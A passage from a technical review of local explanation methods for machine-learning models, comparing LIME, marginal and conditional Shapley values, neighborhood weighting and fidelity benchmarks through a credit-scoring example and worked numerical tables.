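|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fill | masks | none | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional fill | masks | none | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Correlated customers | feature values | none | 1 | 0 |
| Correlated customers | feature values | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Correlated customers | bins | none | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Independent draws | feature values | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0 |

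Correlation between a regression's inputs is called collinearity. If the two features always matched, as they can on LEAP's flat patches, any two coefficients that add up to 1 would fit equally well, and even a tiny ridge penalty would make each 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the regression can still separate their effects, but if the black box isn't exactly linear, the coefficients vary about 2.3 times as much between runs as they would with independent features.

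*A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) points out that a LIME weight describes a change in one feature while the others stay the same, which is unrealistic when features move together. In the bank's case, the coefficients 1 and 0 describe the model correctly, but few customers gain a standard deviation of income without also gaining experience.

### The case for explaining the function

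Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that features a model doesn't use should get no credit. A program's inputs cause its output, however incomes and careers affect each other outside the computer. Changing the income field leaves the other fields as they were. To find the effect of fixing some inputs, one should therefore draw the rest independently of the fixed values.

Unlike LIME's default, Janzing and colleagues' procedure draws replacement values for several features together, which preserves the correlations among those features. It can still produce impossible customers, because it combines the applicant's values with other people's.

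*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, with LIME's default sampler, features the black box doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. This guarantee can fail with a realistic sampler.

Janzing and colleagues directed their argument at SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could be revealed. With two features, it equals the feature's coefficient when the four masks are weighted equally. SHAP's creators defined SHAP values with conditional sampling but used marginal sampling in the software as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider marginal sampling correct despite the definition, which they think is wrong, and they wanted to stop others from switching the software to conditional sampling.

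Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct credit for feature j, where αⱼ is the model's coefficient. Marginal Shapley values of a linear model equal this expression by definition, so conditional Shapley values could not do better.

### The case for staying on the data

The opposing view is that the bank will never have to decide about an impossible applicant, so the model's output for one shouldn't affect the explanation of a real decision. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that marginal sampling doesn't give a controlled test of how a model uses its inputs, because it relies on the model's extrapolation.

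They also show that marginal explanations can differ between models that behave alike on real data. Using US census records, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network had the same test accuracy and agreed with the original on 98.5 percent of the data. Marginal sampling gave sex an importance of zero in the new network, while conditional sampling produced similar explanations for both networks.

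In another test, Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 features that normally agree and made five of them disagree in the outliers. An isolation forest model detected every outlier. An explanation counted as wrong unless those five features received the five largest Shapley values. Marginal sampling gave wrong explanations for a quarter of the outliers with little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling did so much less often. The forest classified many combinations of two ordinary records as outliers, so marginal sampling introduced new anomalies into the calculation.

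This test also favors its designers' position, because they define the correct answer by how they generated the data. That answer explains why a point is unusual, but the forest may have detected the point in some other way.

Frye and colleagues prove that as a model approaches the true probabilities, its conditional Shapley values approach a description of how informative each feature is about the outcome. They checked this on data about drug use by training 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched the conditional explanation of a single forest. This is useful for studying drug use, but it means that two highly accurate models get nearly the same explanation even if they use different features.

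The defense of LIME mentioned earlier, that the black box does return these outputs, is correct but does little to show which sampling method to use. Marginal sampling can give the same applicant different reasons at two banks whose models return the same output for every possible customer, while conditional sampling can do so even when the banks use the same model, because income and experience are correlated only among one bank's customers. Which is worse depends on what the explanation is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly argues that faithfulness to a model does not determine which comparisons count, using notices of refused credit as its case study.

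Current practice is divided between marginal and conditional sampling. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, use marginal sampling by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as having become standard.

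### When one feature causes another

The bank may know why income and years of work are correlated, but both sides ignore the cause. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes it into account by calculating the effect of intervening on a feature instead of fixing the choice of sampler. If more years of work raise income, setting x₂ to 1 raises expected income to 0.9, and years of work get a credit of 0.45. If a third factor, such as age, drives both, setting x₂ does not change income and the credit is 0. The result matches conditional sampling in the first case and marginal sampling in the second.

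*RelShap* (2026) deals with columns computed from other columns. If a table contains a postcode and a region derived from it, respecting that dependency in a linear model moves half of the region's marginal credit to the postcode. Both methods require knowledge that can't be obtained by querying the black box.

### Neighborhood Shapley values

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, propose a middle course. They still replace features with values from real records, but give more weight to records close to the instance. If S is the set of features kept, the output for S is

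v(S) = Σ dᵢ f(zᵢ) / Σ dᵢ, with dᵢ = exp(−D(x, zᵢ)² / σ²)

Here zᵢ is the instance with the features outside S copied from record i. When a 22-year-old applicant's age is replaced, the new age is now mostly 20 or 25 and seldom 60, so her work history usually remains plausible. As σ grows, the result approaches the ordinary marginal Shapley value.

Ordinary Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of all customers. Neighborhood values instead add up to the difference between her score and the average score near her, and they all approach zero as σ shrinks.

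For one unusually warm day in a bicycle rental dataset, temperature had a positive marginal Shapley value but a negative one in a small neighborhood. In other words, warm days have more rentals than average, but this day was warmer than the best temperature for cycling. In the data itself, the correlation between temperature and rentals also changes sign, from 0.47 overall to −0.08 among days with similar temperatures, though −0.08 is close to zero.

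Small neighborhoods can give some credit to features the model ignores, although Ghalebikesabi and colleagues say that they keep the properties of marginal Shapley values, in contrast to conditional sampling, which credits unrelated features. This happens because only replaced features contribute to the distance, so the weights change with the mask. In the bank's example with σ = 1, the four outputs are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.79, in the order of the table of masks. Income gets 0.27 and years of work, which the model ignores, get −0.06. Computing each record's weight once, from all its features, would fix this, giving income 0.21 and years of work 0.

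The values become more variable where records are sparse. Changing σ, like changing LIME's kernel width, requires no new queries, so Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the values over a range of widths.

### Matching the sampler to the purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the data. An applicant who wants to change her score needs to know what the model uses. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their averages. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the conditional one. This must happen for a linear model, because the marginal value is exactly the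 change that results from setting a feature to its mean. The marginal calculation is still the right one for an applicant who can change one entry at a time.

A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response usually cares little about which of several correlated genes a model uses. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal Shapley values did.

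But marginal values did about as well when the researchers switched to an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Changing the model may therefore be easier than changing the sampler when the aim is to learn about the data.

Auditing a model for its use of a protected attribute such as sex can call for either kind of sampling. To find out whether the model uses the sex column directly, an auditor should change only that entry in real records, even if some of the resulting records are improbable. A conditional value can't answer this question, because it can be large even for a column the model doesn't use. But a bank's model can pass this check and still treat men and women differently through related columns such as occupation, as the retrained census network shows.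 Conditional values can reveal that dependence, though Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also identify the related columns.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) say that their test, AXE, can determine whether a model uses protected attributes. AXE finds an instance's nearest neighbors on the features an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's predictions for those neighbors match its prediction for the instance. They report that it detected every attempt to disguise a discriminatory model. But if x₂ in the bank's example were a protected attribute, it would predict most of the bank's decisions even though the model doesn't use it. A good score can therefore reflect correlation alone, and to find out whether the model uses x₂, the auditor would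 still need to change the entry and query the model again.

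## How neighborhoods are compared, and what each one explains

Papers that propose a new neighborhood usually support it with a fidelity score, and the choice of test points can decide which method wins.

### Testing each method on its own samples

LORE's fidelity and ALIME's R² are both computed on points that the method itself generated, and *ABLE* draws each method's test points from that method's own neighborhood. These evaluations are circular because changing the sampler changes the test points as well as the surrogate. A higher score can therefore mean a better surrogate or just a region that is easier to approximate.

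Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, implementations of LIME don't set samples aside for testing, so a surrogate can overfit a small set. *ABLE* addresses this by testing on fresh points, but it draws them from a different region for each method. LIME's R² in those tests ranged from 0.026 for one network to 0.946 for another, so the score depends heavily on how the black box behaves in the region.

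A fidelity score computed on a method's own samples can show whether a linear surrogate suits the region they cover, and it is a fair way to compare two surrogates fitted to the same samples. It can't be used to rank neighborhoods or to tell why fidelity is low. Knab and colleagues point out that poor fidelity can come from badly placed samples or from a surrogate that is too simple.

Shankaranarayana and Runje wrote in the ALIME paper that no suitable metric existed for comparing two different interpretable models. Their other measure of fidelity, the squared error on the instance being explained, can be compared between methods but is easy to make small. Shifting the intercept until the surrogate matches the black box at that instance brings the error to zero without changing any coefficient.

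### One test region for every method

Laugel and colleagues avoid the circularity by scoring every surrogate in the same ball around x, which plays no part in the fitting. But the choice of ball can still favor some surrogates. With enough samples, a line fitted by least squares to points drawn uniformly from the ball has the smallest mean squared error of any line on test points drawn the same way. Laugel and colleagues score with AUC, where this advantage is likely but not guaranteed. The score can therefore show which surrogate best describes the ball, but not whether the ball is the right region to explain.

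*Beyond Linear Surrogates* tests LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on 50,000 points drawn from a normal distribution around the instance, truncated at a maximum radius. LEMON and HF-LIME also train on samples from this distribution. According to the paper, the comparison with LIME is fair because the distribution's spread equals LIME's kernel width.

However, the earlier formula for LIME with binning off gives the weighted samples a standard deviation of √(σ²/(1 + σ²)) on standardized features, which never exceeds 1. The table compares this spread with that of the test points and gives the errors for a neural network on the wine data.

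| Kernel width | Spread LIME is fitted on | Spread of test points | LIME's error | LEMON's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.262 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 4 | 0.811 | 0.339 |

At a width of 4, LIME's linear surrogate extrapolates to points about four times as spread out as the ones it was fitted on. Its error of 0.811 is worse than always predicting 0.5, which can't be off by more than 0.5 when the output is a probability. At a width of 0.1, the spreads match, and LIME's larger error probably comes from having too few samples with meaningful weight. LEMON's average advantage of 47 percent combines these two effects.

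A low error can also mean that there was little to explain. On the breast cancer data, LEMON's error for a naive Bayes classifier was 0.001 at the default width, which is above 4 for 32 features. A linear surrogate can hardly be that accurate over such a wide region unless the classifier's output is nearly constant there.

Han and colleagues found the same dependence in a test that changes features instead of comparing predictions. They explained 100 of a neural network's life expectancy predictions, then altered the features each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods when they set those features to zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad were the best when they added normal noise. Each group did best when the test changed the inputs the same way its methods do to produce explanations.

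### Real records, known coefficients and realism

A bank can also test a surrogate on real customers close to the applicant. This test isn't designed to favor any synthetic sampler, and it doesn't require repayment histories, because the surrogate is compared with the black box's predictions. But it needs enough nearby customers to estimate disagreement precisely. If 20 are close and the surrogate disagrees with the black box on two, the estimated disagreement is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 32 percent.

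Even with plenty of customers, a surrogate can agree with the model on real records and still have the wrong coefficients. The earlier model scores applicants by income alone, and income has a correlation of 0.9 with years of work. A surrogate that gives income a coefficient of 0.55 and years of work 0.45 has an R² of 0.96 on real customers. If income and years of work are drawn independently, its R² drops to 0.60. The surrogate predicts the bank's decisions about actual people, but the test on independent draws shows that it misdescribes the model.

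Explanations can be checked directly when the model being explained is transparent, because the right coefficients are known. Han and colleagues trained a linear regression on the life expectancy data and tested which methods recovered its coefficients. SmoothGrad and plain gradients did, while LIME and KernelSHAP returned each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This product correctly measures the feature's contribution, since replacing the feature with zero removes exactly that amount from the output. Anyone running a recovery test therefore has to specify whether the right answer is a slope or a contribution.

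A linear black box is also a poor test of where to sample, because the same linear function is correct everywhere. A surrogate fitted in any neighborhood can recover it, given enough samples and features that vary separately, so recovery mostly measures sampling error and implementation mistakes. A shallow decision tree is a harder test because different features matter in different places. Success on a shallow tree still doesn't guarantee success on the bank's model of several hundred trees, for which nobody knows the correct explanations.

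Realism scores measure how closely the samples resemble real data. They can show that the black box is being queried about impossible applicants, but they don't evaluate the surrogate. *Making explainability algorithms more robust with GANs* (2020), a blog post about CTGAN-LIME, describes CTGAN's samples as more realistic than LIME's. Even if they are, more realistic samples don't necessarily make the explanation more local. A sampler that returned random customers from the bank's files would be more realistic still, but its surrogate would describe the black box's behavior across the customer base instead of near the applicant.

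### Six neighborhoods for one instance

In their plots of the crescents, described earlier, Poyiadzi and colleagues compared the neighborhoods of six methods for one instance instead of comparing scores.

| Method | How it samples, in their description | How it weights samples |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | normal cloud around the instance | by distance |
| Local Surrogate (they call it GSLS) | evenly in a ball around the nearest point of the other class | equally |
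| LEAP | normal cloud on a flat patch fitted to nearby data | by distance on the patch |
| PALEX | copies some of the instance's features and takes the rest from the data | by shared frequent patterns |
| LORE | genetic search for samples of both classes | equally |
| KernelSHAP | fixes subsets of the instance's features and averages over the rest | by the size of the subset |

The plots show that the methods sample different regions. Poyiadzi and colleagues infer from this that the explanations differ, but they don't measure by how much. If the black box is linear, six different neighborhoods could give the same coefficients. The table also centers LIME's samples on the instance, while Laugel and colleagues center them on the mean of the data. Other descriptions of LIME conflict in the same way. *Green LIME* acknowledges arguments for both centers and uses the instance because this makes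 comparison with its own method easier. Two benchmarks can therefore report results for "LIME" but use different neighborhoods.

To show that explanations can conflict, Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a random forest on the Adult census data and picked one person at random. LIME and KernelSHAP, both with default settings, gave conflicting explanations of the model's prediction for that person. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but a practitioner who meets such a conflict has no way to decide between the two explanations.

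KernelSHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong. As *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* explains, KernelSHAP masks features relative to a baseline. It therefore measures what the applicant's value contributes compared with that baseline. Suppose the bank's score rises steadily with income and the applicant's income is exactly average. KernelSHAP with an average baseline gives income a contribution of zero, because her income does not move her score away from the average. LIME with binning off gives income a positive slope, because earning more would raise her score.

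Poyiadzi and colleagues blame the methods' differing and often unstated aims. They argue that researchers proposed solutions before defining the problem, so an explanation can't be traced back to anything a user needed to know. KernelSHAP does have a formal target, the Shapley value, but computing it in practice requires approximations that assume independent features and a linear model. Poyiadzi and colleagues want objectives to come from studies of what users need.

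Later work answers part of this criticism. Han and colleagues show that LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods all approximate the black box but differ in neighborhood and loss function, which they think explains why the methods disagree. They recommend methods that recover the black box whenever it is simple enough, but users must still choose a neighborhood that suits their situation. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) asks researchers to state which questions a method can answer, much as a statistician would for a mean or a correlation. This seems right, and doing so would have prevented some of the confusing comparisons above.

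### Benchmarks that change only the sampler

To isolate the effect of the neighborhood, an experiment must hold the surrogate, the penalty and the test points fixed. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* observes that researchers using the LIME framework have focused mainly on the choice of surrogate. The comparison of LIME with LEMON nearly isolates the effect of the sampler, since both fit linear surrogates, but the mismatched clouds of test points make it unreliable at large kernel widths.

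In *Improving Local Fidelity and Interpretability of LIME*, Yasui and Sato (2025) replace LIME's sampler with a conditional variational autoencoder and keep everything else fixed. They report better fidelity and interpretability than existing methods. Their method also did well on stability and running time, though not as well as methods designed for those purposes. Because only the sampler changed, the gain is easier to attribute to the samples. But a learned sampler can change both how realistic the samples are and how far they lie from the instance. Separating those effects would require a control with unrealistic samples at the same distances.

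A benchmark also has to distinguish a sampler that finds the same answer faster from one that finds a different answer. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) points out that GLIME samples from a fixed distribution, which doesn't adapt to the results of earlier queries. The paper favors perturbations in directions where the explanation's coefficients are still uncertain. This can save queries, which is useful when each one costs money, but it doesn't determine which region to explain.

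Running both samplers with many more samples can help show whether their explanations differ because of chance or because of the neighborhood, since differences due to chance shrink as the sample grows. *Understanding surrogate explanations* fits 500 surrogates at every radius, each on a new draw, and plots their scores and coefficients. If the coefficients at two radii differ by much more than the spread among the 500, the difference is due to the radius.

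### One function, three slopes

A function of one feature is enough to show why no score can pick a neighborhood by itself. Take

f(x) = sigmoid(10(x − 1)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 1)))

and explain its output at x = 0. The output there is 0.00005. It reaches 0.5 at x = 1, the decision boundary, and then levels off near 1. The slope at any point is 10 · f(x) · (1 − f(x)), which is about 0.0005 at x = 0 and 2.5 at x = 1.

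If the samples come from a normal distribution, the slope of the best line equals the average slope of f over that distribution. We fit one line to samples centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, one to samples centered at 1 with the same standard deviation, and one to samples centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the slope of each line and its root mean squared error on each of the three sets of samples.

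| Line fitted to | Slope | Error on small cloud at 0 | Error on small cloud at 1 | Error on wide cloud at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cloud at 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0000003 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Small cloud at 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.00005 | 3.1 |
| Wide cloud at 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Each line fits its own cloud better than the other lines do. When each line is scored only on its own samples, the lines for the two small clouds both have an R² above 0.99, although their slopes differ by a factor of about 5,500. The line for the wide cloud has an R² of 0.52.

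The slope of 0.0005 at x = 0 means that a tiny change there will have almost no effect. It is a bad guide to larger changes, since extending it as a straight line puts the decision boundary at about x = 1,100 instead of 1. The slope at one point doesn't constrain a flexible function elsewhere, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this even for polynomials. Knowing a limit on how fast the slope changes helps a little. Here the slope changes by at most 9.6 per unit, so the slope at x = 0 guarantees a rising output only over the next 0.0001 units.

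The slope of 2.5 describes a borderline case, where moving x from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output by 0.05. For someone at x = 0 who wants the other decision, the location of the boundary is at least as useful as the slope there, because it shows how far she has to move. The line predicts −2 for her, so it can't explain her current score.

The slope of 0.24 is an average over inputs spread widely around her, most of them on flat parts of the curve. It suits someone who wants to know how the feature relates to the output in general. It is also roughly the largest slope that any normal distribution centered on 0 can produce. With a standard deviation of 10, the slope falls to 0.04, because even more of the samples lie where the curve is flat. Widening the neighborhood around her therefore never produces the slope found at the boundary.

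With a second feature, the neighborhood can change the ranking of the features as well as the size of their coefficients. Suppose the score also rises by 0.01 for each unit of the second feature. That feature ranks first in the small cloud at 0, where its coefficient is 22 times as large as that of x, but x ranks first at the boundary, with a coefficient 250 times as large as the second feature's.

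The neighborhood matters for f only because a straight line can't match f everywhere. A logistic curve fitted to the probabilities recovers f exactly from any of the three clouds, with a coefficient of 10 on the log-odds scale, which removes the conflict between the three slopes. For most black boxes no such surrogate exists, so the user has to choose a neighborhood that fits the question.

| Neighborhood | Question it answers | Data needed | Main risk |
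|---|---|---|---|
| Very small, around the instance | What would a slight change do to this output? | queries and feature scales | coefficients near zero where the model is flat |
| Around the nearest boundary | What separates this case from the other decision? | queries and feature scales | depends on which stretch of boundary the search finds, and may exclude the instance |
| Wide, such as LIME's default for tables | How does each feature relate to the output across the data? | averages and spreads, or bin frequencies | hides local effects and includes impossible cases |
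| Masks with a baseline | What does each present value add compared with the baseline? | a baseline or background records | the answer changes with the baseline |
| Genetic search on both sides of the boundary | Which simple rules separate this case from similar ones? | the values each feature takes, and many queries | rules vary between runs |
| Real records or a learned sampler | How does the output vary among plausible similar cases? | training data or similar records | too few records for unusual cases, and correlated features can share credit |
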